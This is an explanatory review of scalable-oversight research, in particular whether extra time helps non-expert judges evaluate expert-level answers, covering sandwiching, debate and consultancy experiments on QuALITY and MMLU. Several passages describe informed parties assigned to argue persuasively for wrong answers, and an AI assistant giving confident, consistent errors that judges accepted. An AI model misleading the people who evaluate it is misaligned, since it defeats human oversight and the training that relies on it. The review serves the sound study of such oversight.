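# Whether more time lets non-experts evaluate expert-level answers

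## What the question is and how it can be measured

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind AI chat assistants, train them partly on human judgments. Raters compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and the company adjusts the model to write more answers like those. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. But models now answer questions in medicine, law and programming that most raters could not have answered themselves, and a rater who cannot see the error in an answer may well mark that answer as the better one.

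Time is the easiest to supply of the things a non-expert rater lacks. An employer can allow thirty minutes per answer instead of three, but can't quickly give a rater a surgeon's expertise. How much of the surgeon's advantage the extra time can replace has to be measured.

Scalable oversight, the field that studies this kind of supervision, has two common definitions, which differ in what they imply about the value of more time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. More time solves a shortage of human hours almost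 by definition, but it solves a shortage of knowledge only as far as people can use the time to learn. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and separately discusses tasks on which non-experts struggle to grade answers at all. The evidence on both problems comes from experiments, since *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight procedure in production.

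In these experiments, a judge is the person or model that decides which of several answers is right, or whether a single answer is right. A non-expert is a judge who lacks the knowledge, skill or source text needed to answer the question reliably without help.

A judge can use extra time to read material already at hand, to search for material, or to question someone who knows more. A judge who reads learns at a fairly steady rate until the text runs out or becomes too hard to understand. Searching is less predictable, because the judge has to know what to look for and recognise it when it turns up. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked freelancers which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Lojban is a constructed language, and hardly any of the freelancers had ever learned one. The two sentences differed in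 a single word, so a few minutes with an online dictionary could help a lot. The same people also judged questions about surgery and the law of evidence, where a layperson may read the relevant page without realising that it is relevant. Questioning someone who knows more can be faster than reading or searching if that person is honest. A dishonest person may use the extra time to make a better case for the wrong answer.

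### Answering a question and evaluating an answer

People who judge AI output usually have an answer in front of them and must decide whether to accept it, which is often much less work than finding it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, where solving the puzzle takes many attempts but checking a finished grid is trivial. Similarly, a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but a person can quickly check whether it works.

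Leike, Krueger and colleagues based the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. "Easily" could mean with less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They made an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, because a judge who can reliably tell whether "yes" is correct can already answer the question. Even for these tasks, they thought evaluation would be easier if the judge also asked for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than devising one.

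This exception matters because experimenters like multiple-choice questions, which they can mark without consulting an expert each time. In such experiments, the judge mostly evaluates the argument, quotation or search result that comes with each option. An experiment that offered only the options would measure the judge's ability to answer questions rather than to evaluate answers.

The length of the answer matters too. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said that people would find it very hard to reliably evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because they already miss many bugs in ordinary code. If a second model points to a suspected bug, though, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been. One confirmed error is enough to reject an answer, but accepting it on its merits requires checking everywhere an error could be, which takes longer for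 longer answers.

Checking a solution is easier than finding one for some problems, such as Sudoku and equations, but not for all. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

To know whether non-experts judged correctly, an experimenter needs a source of right answers. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a design that supplies one. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. One suggested task was translation between English and French, with supervisors who are fluent in one language and have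 at most a dictionary for the other. Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022.

In a sandwiching experiment, experts only check the result. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a reader's stricter wording, that experts should be completely absent from the training process and that none of their data should be used in it. The rule is strict because the experiment is meant to prepare for models that exceed nearly all people in nearly all fields, when there will be no expert to ask.

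One commenter on Cotra's post compared the set-up to a business owner, who knows roughly what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter wrote that people have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good solution in practice. The comparison is loose, since a contract has no answer key, but it is a fair warning that more time may not make up for a lack of expertise, because business owners can usually take as long as they like over a draft and still hire lawyers.

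How to interpret such a study depends heavily on how the researchers obtain their non-experts. They can recruit people who have never studied the subject or, as another commenter suggested, take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts. If a time limit is all that makes someone a non-expert, giving them more time should restore most of the lost accuracy. That experiment shows how quickly people read and think, but provides much less evidence about whether extra time can substitute for training such as a medical degree.

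Two procedures let the judge hear from informed parties. One is debate, in which two informed parties argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. The hope is that neither can rely on a claim that the other can show the judge is wrong.

In consultancy, the judge questions one informed party, the consultant, whom the experimenters assign to argue for the right answer half of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right half of the time, and accuracy above that reflects some ability to tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one.

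Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared the two procedures using judges who had not read a short story and debaters or consultants who had. They called this difference between the parties an expertise gap. It can be measured as the difference in accuracy between non-experts and people who have the needed knowledge or have read the source. Michael and colleagues recognized that unlimited time could eliminate the gap, because the debaters could eventually quote the entire story to the judge. They therefore deducted a small amount from the judge's score for each additional round.

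### Chance-corrected accuracy and the share of the gap closed

Raw percentages are hard to compare when one experiment offers two options and another offers four, because guessing yields 50% in one and 25% in the other. A standard correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

chance-corrected accuracy = (A − c) / (1 − c)

Here A is accuracy and c is the chance rate. To express how far extra time replaces expertise, one divides the accuracy gained from the time by the expertise gap at the shorter time:

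share of the gap closed = (A_long − A_short) / (A_expert − A_short)

In an invented experiment with four-option questions, non-experts get 40% right with five minutes per question and 55% right with thirty minutes, while specialists get 85% right. The chance-corrected accuracies are (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20 for the short time, 0.40 for the long time and 0.80 for the specialists. The extra time closes (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.45, or one third, of the initial gap between non-experts and specialists. The corrected figures give the same share, 0.20 / 0.60, because the correction divides both differences by 0.75. The correction is useful for comparing accuracy between experiments with different numbers of options, because 40% on four options and 60% on two both give a corrected accuracy of 0.20.

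The share is imprecise. With one hundred independent judgments at each time limit, the 15-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so even if the 45-point gap were known exactly, the share could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two thirds. If the specialists had been only five points better than the hurried non-experts, the ratio would be close to meaningless. The specialists' time also matters, because if they had two hours per question, their 85% reflects time as well as training.

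Help from an AI system creates a different difficulty, because it can raise accuracy without any extra time. In the second of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-option questions. They saw an answer from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that such answers were correct most of the time, but not that the true figure was 75%. Those who received no further guidance averaged 74%, which they could have matched in seconds by accepting every answer. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%. That group is small and its members varied widely, but the comparison shows that it could be a serious mistake to credit the whole gain over guessing to either the AI or the 20 minutes.

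Recchia and colleagues asked participants for a probability before the AI's answer, after it, and again after the search. Searching made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. When an AI is right three times out of four, trusting it more raises the average probability that people give to the correct answer, even if they get no better at catching its mistakes. Accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong is therefore more informative.

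### Assigned time and chosen time

Many studies let judges work until they are satisfied, while software records the minutes or rounds they use. Comparing quick verdicts with slow ones in these records gives weak evidence about whether more time helps, because people spend longer on questions they find hard.

Suppose that half of the questions in the invented experiment are easy and half are hard. Judges given five minutes get 55% of the easy questions right and 25% of the hard ones, which is no better than guessing. Judges given thirty minutes get 65% and 45% right. The averages are the same 40% and 55% as before, so the extra time raises accuracy by 15 points. Now suppose that the judges choose their own time, and that they stop after five minutes on every easy question and use all thirty on every hard one. Their quick verdicts will be 55% accurate and their slow ones 45%. Extra time will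 appear to lower accuracy by 10 points, although it helped on both kinds of question. The bias can also exaggerate the benefit of time, if conscientious judges take longer and would have been more accurate anyway.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people questioned an AI assistant for as many turns as they liked. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, conversations averaged 4.52 human turns when the final answer was correct and 5.60 when it was wrong. In a replication the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. On questions about a story, there was no significant relationship between the number of turns and correctness. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they did not. That seems plausible, and it would mean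 that a long conversation was mainly a sign that the participant did not know the answer. The averages do not show that extra turns reduced accuracy, and they are compatible with every turn having helped.

Randomly assigned time limits avoid the problem. If chance decides whether a judge gets five minutes or thirty on a given question, hard questions and able judges will be spread about equally across both conditions, and a difference in accuracy beyond sampling error is the effect of the limit. That may differ from the effect of the time actually spent, since a judge with thirty minutes may stop after six. The experimenter has to compare everyone who was allowed thirty minutes with everyone who was allowed five. Judges choose how much of their time to use, so selecting only those who used all of it could make the groups differ in ability or question difficulty again.

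Giving all participants the same time target is a weaker design. Recchia and colleagues asked everyone to aim for 20 minutes of searching. They told the first 67 participants to use any remaining time to check more claims in the AI's answer. The other 39 could stop early or continue past 20 minutes, which few did, and earned $15 for each correct answer. Among participants without extra guidance, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Because the pay changed along with the stopping rule, and participants were not randomly assigned to waves, the equal accuracy cannot show that the stopping rule made no difference. Recchia and colleagues call for experiments on whether more time or computation raises or lowers accuracy when the judge initially believes the wrong answer.

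## Reading a story in seconds, in minutes or in full

An experimenter can turn a layperson into an expert on a short story in half an hour by having them read it, since reading the story is all the layperson lacks. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected 6,737 questions about such texts to test language models, and several experiments on human judges have since used them. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. They average 5,159 words and punctuation marks, which later papers round to 5,000 words. In their 2022 slides on *QuALITY*, Pang and colleagues put the average reading time at 25 minutes.

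Freelance writers, most of whom had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options. They earned a bonus for every question that careful readers found clear and most hurried readers got wrong, which encouraged them to avoid questions that a quick search could answer. For example, a reader might try to answer "How many caves had Garmon and Rolf traveled through before their crash?" by searching the page for "caves", but "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?" has no obvious search term.

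### Forty-five seconds or no limit

Pang and colleagues then had other people answer the questions, some with a time limit and some without. Timed readers could first study the question and its options for as long as they liked. When they pressed a button, the text appeared for 40 seconds, during which they could skim it or search for words. The text then disappeared, and they had five seconds to choose an answer. Untimed readers read the whole text carefully and answered all 20 of the writers' questions about it, along with three short questions about the quality of each one. This took them 50 to 60 minutes.

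Both groups came from the same pool of 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and all of them had passed the same reading test. The experimenters assigned the time limit, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of time, though not completely, because workers could take either kind of task and earned 20 cents per right answer in the timed one and 50 cents in the other.

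Timed readers got 48.2% of the questions right. Individual untimed readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.31 and 0.88. The 91.2% is slightly inflated because the official answer was the majority vote of the writer and those same readers. Pang and colleagues also tested new untimed readers on 367 questions, with three people answering each. The majority vote was right 93.5% of the time, which they report as human accuracy. Voting cancels some individual mistakes, so one person should expect to score slightly lower.

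In this design, the untimed readers serve as both the judges with more time and the experts, so a full reading closes the gap between non-experts and experts by definition. This makes QuALITY an unusually favourable case for extra time.

About half of the questions form a "hard" subset, which contains every question that at most two of the five timed readers answered correctly. The three-person vote of untimed readers was right on 89.1% of these and on 97.0% of the others. The figures for all questions are a fairer measure of what a full reading adds than the gap on the hard subset, where the timed readers scored 40% at most because of how the questions were selected. Some questions are in the subset because those five people were unlucky, and five new timed readers would probably do better on them.

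Two other results make the timed score harder to interpret. The score rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, although the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think that people found better ways to search, which seems likely, though a small pay rise after the first round and the exclusion of some inaccurate workers may have contributed. Practice may therefore have added almost 20 points. Also, a language model trained on similar questions scored 43.3% from the questions and options alone. People can presumably guess better than 25% without the text too. If so, the 40 seconds with the text helped less than the corrected accuracy of 0.31 implies.

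### Ninety seconds, with quotations and arguments

An experimenter can give readers help from someone who has read the story, rather than more time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tried this in April 2022 in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They cut each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The wrong option was either one that most timed readers had picked or one that most untimed readers had named as the best distractor.

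Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one, in up to 500 characters. Each also attached one to three short quotations from the story, which Parrish and colleagues called snippets. Whenever a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

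The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers. They had unlimited time with the question and the options, then 90 seconds with the story, and then another 30 seconds to choose an answer. They had only the story in one condition, the story and snippets for both options in another, and the story, snippets and arguments in the last. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the text. Each worker alternated between the conditions in a balanced order, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results. Because the time limit was the same in every condition, the main experiment compares kinds of help and can't measure the effect of time.

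Snippets improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy for three groups of questions, divided by how they had chosen the wrong option. Across the groups, judges were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in all three groups, by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect, which is reasonable given how small the differences are.

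Judges responded to the arguments, but partly to the wrong features. Ten more words made an option about 1.2 points more popular, and one more snippet made it 4.2 points more popular, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. In a survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. These workers were no more or less accurate than those who used the arguments.

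With the story alone, corrected accuracy was between 0.25 and 0.40. The QuALITY readers, who had half the time, scored 0.31. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different sets of options, but it gives no sign that doubling the time made much difference.

The recorded times support the same conclusion. Most workers submitted before the 90 seconds were up, after a median of 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with both snippets and arguments. Snippets both saved time and raised accuracy. Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate than quick ones. Comparing workers' averages is less misleading than comparing quick and slow verdicts, because averaging over many questions removes most of the effect of people spending longer on hard ones. But slow workers may have been weaker readers who needed the time, so the lack of a correlation doesn't show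 that time was useless to them.

### Sixty, ninety and one hundred and twenty seconds

Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit in a pilot with a smaller group of judges who had already done better than chance on timed questions. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several people complained that they couldn't finish reading the arguments, so in the second round half the questions had a 90-second limit. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120.

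In their discussion section, Parrish and colleagues write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made "virtually no difference", and that judges tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In an appendix, they instead report a very small increase in accuracy from 60 to 90 seconds, and that longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. Both descriptions could be accurate if longer limits helped judges who had only the story and slightly hurt the others. They published these results as a bar chart without percentages, so the size of either effect is unclear.

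Judges also gained practice over the rounds, and the writers learned after each one which of their arguments had fooled people. So only comparisons within a round are reasonably fair, and no round used both the 60-second and 120-second limits. The pilot makes a large effect from an extra half-minute unlikely, but a gain of one or two points would have been easy to miss.

### Five minutes, with counter-arguments

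The arguments may have failed because neither writer had replied to the other. In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had new writers attack the existing arguments and gave judges more time to weigh the exchange (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*).

They also chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants from a freelancing site and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. In that pilot, the better judges had no time limit for the snippets and arguments, and took a median of 73 seconds over their first judgment, before they could see the story. The workers in April had spent a median of 57 seconds on everything, including the story, so many of them had probably skimmed the arguments. For the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes per judgment and made the story available throughout. Judges made a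 first judgment and then a second, and those who were seeing arguments also saw the counter-arguments for the second.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider that ran from full confidence in one option to full confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. Abstaining earned 15 cents. A fully confident answer earned 60 cents if it was right and cost 60 cents if it was wrong. Less confident answers had smaller stakes. Parrish and colleagues set these amounts so that judges would do best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure.

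Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Some explained that they disliked looking indecisive, or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. Parrish and colleagues therefore raised the reward for abstaining from 15 to 20 cents, cut the top prize from 60 to 45 cents, and cut the top penalty from 60 to 55 cents. For a judge who was 70% sure, answering with full confidence had earned an average of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 60 = 24 cents. Under the new amounts it earned 0.7 × 45 − 0.3 × 55 = 15 cents, less than the reward for abstaining. The changes raised the intended threshold for answering to 75% confidence.

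The percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions were as follows.

| Bonus scheme | Material besides the story | Judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets | First | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets | Second | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets and arguments | First | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | Second | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
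| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets | First | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 |
| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets | Second | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets and arguments | First | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets, arguments and counter-arguments | Second | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Arguments again did not help. Under the first scheme judges did slightly worse with them, and adding counter-arguments did not reverse this, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments themselves and gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10, so poor writing is probably not the reason. They suspect that for some questions, such as those about a story's mood, a good case can be made for either option.

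Judges who saw only snippets had up to five more minutes with the story for their second judgment. Under the first scheme, the percentage of right answers was the same as before. Under the second scheme, they abstained less often, and the percentage of right answers rose while the percentage of wrong answers didn't change. A second look may have given cautious judges enough confidence to answer, but the change is too small to rely on.

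The stricter scheme also tested how well judges knew which of their answers were wrong. On first judgments with snippets alone, right answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by 3.4. If the questions were equally hard under both schemes, judges gave up more than three right answers for every mistake they avoided. Had they withdrawn answers at random, they would have lost 4.4 right answers for every mistake avoided, so they were only a little better than chance at spotting their own mistakes.

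Judges had snippets in both April and October, so comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much the longer time limit helped. If the October judges had tossed a coin instead of abstaining, about 79% of their first answers would have been right under the first scheme, compared with 72% to 74% in April. After correcting for guessing, that gain closes about a quarter of the gap between the April judges and the untimed QuALITY readers. The effect of the extra time alone may well be smaller, because the October judges were the better half of a selected group.

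Arguments may offer little to judges who can check the story themselves. Michael and colleagues later withheld the story and let the judge decide when to end the debate, and got better results. Outside reading comprehension, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judged 62.0% of claims about the disease correctly before an AI debate and 69.0% afterwards.

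### Why thirty seconds buy so little

An average QuALITY text takes 25 minutes to read, and thirty seconds is 2% of that. If accuracy rose in proportion to the amount read, thirty seconds would close about 2% of the 43-point gap between timed and untimed readers, which is less than one point and could hardly have been detected by the pilot. Five minutes would close about a fifth of the gap. However, the unaided five-minute readers tested by Bowman and colleagues averaged about 49% on four-option questions, excluding one who scored 89%. That is no better than the 45-second readers of QuALITY, although the two groups were different people answering different samples of questions.

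Readers in a hurry search the text rather than start at the top, and the part they need is often short. Pang and colleagues asked untimed readers how much of the text each question required. For the hard subset, these readers judged that at least a third of the text was necessary only 26.1% of the time. More than half of the time, they thought a long paragraph or two would be enough. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of language models that reuses some of these stories, likewise reports that extracted paragraphs are enough to solve most QuALITY questions. A timed reader who found the right paragraph might need only seconds, while one who searched for the wrong word could waste several minutes. This would explain why practice raised the scores of timed readers so much more than longer limits did in the pilot.

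Finding the right passage can't be the only difficulty, because judges who were given snippets still did much worse than a full reader. One question in the April study asked what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The right answer was that he didn't realise he would be a celebrity in a certain bar, and the wrong one was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. Both writers quoted real sentences from the story. A judge who knows Si only from these quotations has little basis for deciding whether an episode shows his humility or just his taste in gifts. Pang and colleagues also doubt that excerpts are enough. When they gave language models about 300 words of each text, selected with the help of the correct answer, the best model scored 78.3%, 15 points below people. Language models in 2021 were weak readers, which may explain some of that gap.

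Pay gave judges another reason to stop early. In April, judges earned 15 cents per judgment, plus 40 cents if it was right, which Parrish and colleagues estimated at $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time. At that rate, thirty seconds are worth almost 14 cents, so spending them on the current question instead of starting another paid more only if they raised the chance of a right answer by at least 34 percentage points. In the October pilot, where judges had up to five minutes with the story, half of the better judges' verdicts took less than two minutes, so a higher limit would not have helped with those.

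A full reading also takes little time per answer when readers answer many questions about the same text. The untimed QuALITY readers spent up to an hour on each text but answered 20 questions about it, which comes to at most three minutes per answer. The October judges could have spent longer than that on a single judgment. Timed readers had ten questions about ten different texts, so they had to start with an unfamiliar text each time. An employer whose raters must evaluate many answers about one contract or code base might therefore gain more by letting them study it once than by adding a minute to every answer, provided that they can understand what they read.

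## The 2022 sandwiching experiment with an unreliable AI assistant

Bowman and colleagues let hurried readers question an AI assistant that had the whole story in its input, whereas Parrish and colleagues gave hurried readers quotations and arguments that writers had prepared in advance. Bowman and colleagues also ran their experiment on MMLU exam questions, for which participants had no text to consult but could take as long as they liked. The two tasks therefore give separate evidence about what non-experts can do with an assistant when they lack time and when they lack sources.

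Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a company that recruits workers to write and rate data for AI developers. They paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. After excluding two people, they had four left on each task. The participants answered 100 four-option questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. When working alone, they could not use the web or any other outside source.

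The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that its developers had trained on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. It did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to type or paste in whatever they wanted it to consider. On QuALITY, the conversation opened with the story, and participants had five minutes before the software submitted whichever answer they had selected. The instructions told them not to read the story from start to finish.

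### Accuracy with and without the assistant

The percentages of right answers were as follows.

| Who answered | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant, shown five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Assistant, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
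| Participants with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the assistant, pooled vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The pooled vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to the confident ones. The time limits apply only to the participants.

With no time limit, unaided participants scored 57.2% on MMLU, almost 33 points below the expert estimate of about 90%. More time doesn't teach someone who has never studied property law what a negative covenant is. It can help with a calculation or with ruling out a silly option, and some of the participants' score probably came from that. The expert estimate is also uncertain, because it is the MMLU paper's hypothesis about how a committee of experts would score, and no such committee was tested.

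By the same formula used for time, the assistant's help closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Both expert figures describe groups, so pooled votes are a fairer comparison, and they give 50% on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY. But with 100 questions in each condition, the difference between two pooled votes has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is as large as the pooled gain on MMLU and a third of the gain on QuALITY.

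The assistant also did better with more computation. Bowman and colleagues had it write 20 separate chains of reasoning for each question, used a second model that predicts human preferences to pick the best one, and had the assistant answer based on that chain. This raised its accuracy on QuALITY by 7.7 points. On MMLU, the procedure included the five solved examples, so the fair baseline is 61.9% and the gain is 3.7 points. They report no result for a single chain of reasoning, so the gains could come from the reasoning itself or from choosing among 20 attempts.

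### What the participants did with their time

Conversations averaged 10.9 turns on MMLU and 6.3 on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the time limit. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, counting only the participants' own turns, and found averages of about 4.8 and 4.5, so the size of the difference depends partly on which turns are counted.

The difference in resets was larger. Participants could press a button to clear the assistant's memory of the conversation, and they did so 2.0 times per question on MMLU but 0.1 times on QuALITY. Resetting was useful because once the assistant had made a mistake, it tended to keep its later replies in that conversation consistent with it. Participants who had time asked whether one answer option was true, reset the assistant, asked about the next option, and looked for inconsistencies. They also asked for definitions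 and specific facts before showing the assistant the whole question, which one participant said "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They came to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

On QuALITY, participants mostly used the assistant to find relevant passages in the story. They asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story to check that the quotation was real. Even a paraphrase often contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

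The assistant was erratic. In one conversation, a participant asked what harm resulted from a space captain's night in a pleasure palace. The assistant correctly replied that a pirate had escaped, but supported this with a quote about a letter from the captain's girlfriend. The participant then asked about details from the answer options one by one. When asked whether anyone had mugged the captain, the assistant said yes and described a space battle. It did better on whether he had a girlfriend and whether he had gone into rehab, and the participant chose the right option.

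Cross-examination is less useful against an error that the assistant makes consistently. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. In separate conversations, a participant asked whether it was laissez-faire leadership and whether it was authoritarian leadership. The assistant answered "false" both times. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the right answer was authoritarian. One small sign of error was that the assistant put democratic leadership first in one conversation and participative leadership first in the other, but a layperson could easily take those for the same thing.

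It is unclear how much the questioning added on MMLU. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. A rough calculation supports this. If unaided participants either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57.2% means that they know 43% of the answers. If they accept the assistant's direct answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what the assisted participants scored. This probably overstates the score from deferring, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the assistant too. Still, participants could have achieved the MMLU result without any skill at detecting the assistant's errors. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points less than participants actually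 scored, and checking quotations could account for the difference.

### Confident errors and revealed answers

The assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On QuALITY it fell from 17 to 7 points because unaided participants had underrated themselves, but on MMLU it rose from 6 to 12. Participants could check the assistant's claims against the story on QuALITY, while on MMLU they could only compare its claims with each other and with what they already knew.

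Pooling the votes didn't remove the confident errors. On MMLU, the four assisted participants reached the highest possible joint confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and were right on 81% of those. About 16 of their 22 errors were therefore made at 99% confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of their 14 errors were made at that level. An employer who sent only the doubtful answers to an expert would have missed most of the errors.

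Participants also saw the right answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues did this to encourage them to try different ways of questioning the assistant and keep the ones that worked. They acknowledge that it removes much of the difficulty, since someone supervising a more capable system would have to decide whether a method is reliable without an answer key. The feedback may not have mattered much, because accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the questions to the second. However, participants could have learned how far to trust the assistant within the first few questions.

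Everyone completed the assisted questions first, so any practice should have raised the unaided scores and made the assistant look less useful. Boredom or fatigue would have lowered those scores and made the assistant look more useful.

### The two excluded participants

The two people Bowman and colleagues excluded had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can supply, and these two seemed to lack very little. The researchers couldn't completely rule out cheating, but concluded from their other contact with the pair that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

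The exclusion makes the assistant's benefit look larger than it would be for everyone hired. If each task began with five people, including the excluded fifth person would raise unaided accuracy to 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. If the assistant had made no difference to the two excluded people, the average gain would have been about 15 points on MMLU instead of 18, and 23 on QuALITY instead of 28. The main result would still hold, but Bowman and colleagues concede that removing such people makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistant doesn't help.

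With five minutes per story, the speed reader scored within a few points of readers who had no time limit, and about 40 points above the average of the other four. If that score is genuine, the value of a given number of minutes depends heavily on who is reading. A study with four or five people per task is too small to measure how much.

### The comparison with extra time

The experiment was not designed to isolate the effect of time. On QuALITY, Bowman and colleagues gave everyone the same five minutes, so the 28-point gain comes from the assistant and not from a longer limit. On MMLU, participants chose how long to take, and the assisted ones presumably took longer because they had to talk with the assistant. The experiment lacked a group of unaided people who spent as much extra time on each question as the dialogue took and had something useful to do in that time.

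For exam questions, that would mean searching the web or a textbook, because the unaided participants already had unlimited time to think. For the stories, it would mean more reading. Unaided readers could not match the assisted participants' 77% in five minutes, and a full reading of about 25 minutes is more than enough, so they would probably need something in between, such as ten or fifteen minutes, which no participant was given.

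### Later experiments with assistants

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 provide parts of the comparison. In the first of two experiments, Recchia and colleagues tested whether conversation helps participants who know almost nothing about the subject. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Participants had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but could not use the web. The researchers taught them all the techniques that the 2022 participants had found useful, including resets and separate true-or-false questions.

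Participants took a median of about seven minutes per question, although the instructions allowed more than ten. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but the model answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The half of participants who also saw arguments for both options before the conversation scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, 192 cases in all. Participants got 72 of them right, or 38%, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72, the assistant had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Cross-examination sometimes works, but here it didn't work often enough to make up for the right answers that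 participants abandoned. Recchia and colleagues think that seven minutes may have been too short.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a larger study, had people answer 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, alone and with one of two models. Among participants who tried each question alone before using the AI, 54% of the wrong answers became right and 10% of the right answers became wrong. No group made a second attempt without the AI, so some of those corrections may have come from seeing the question again.

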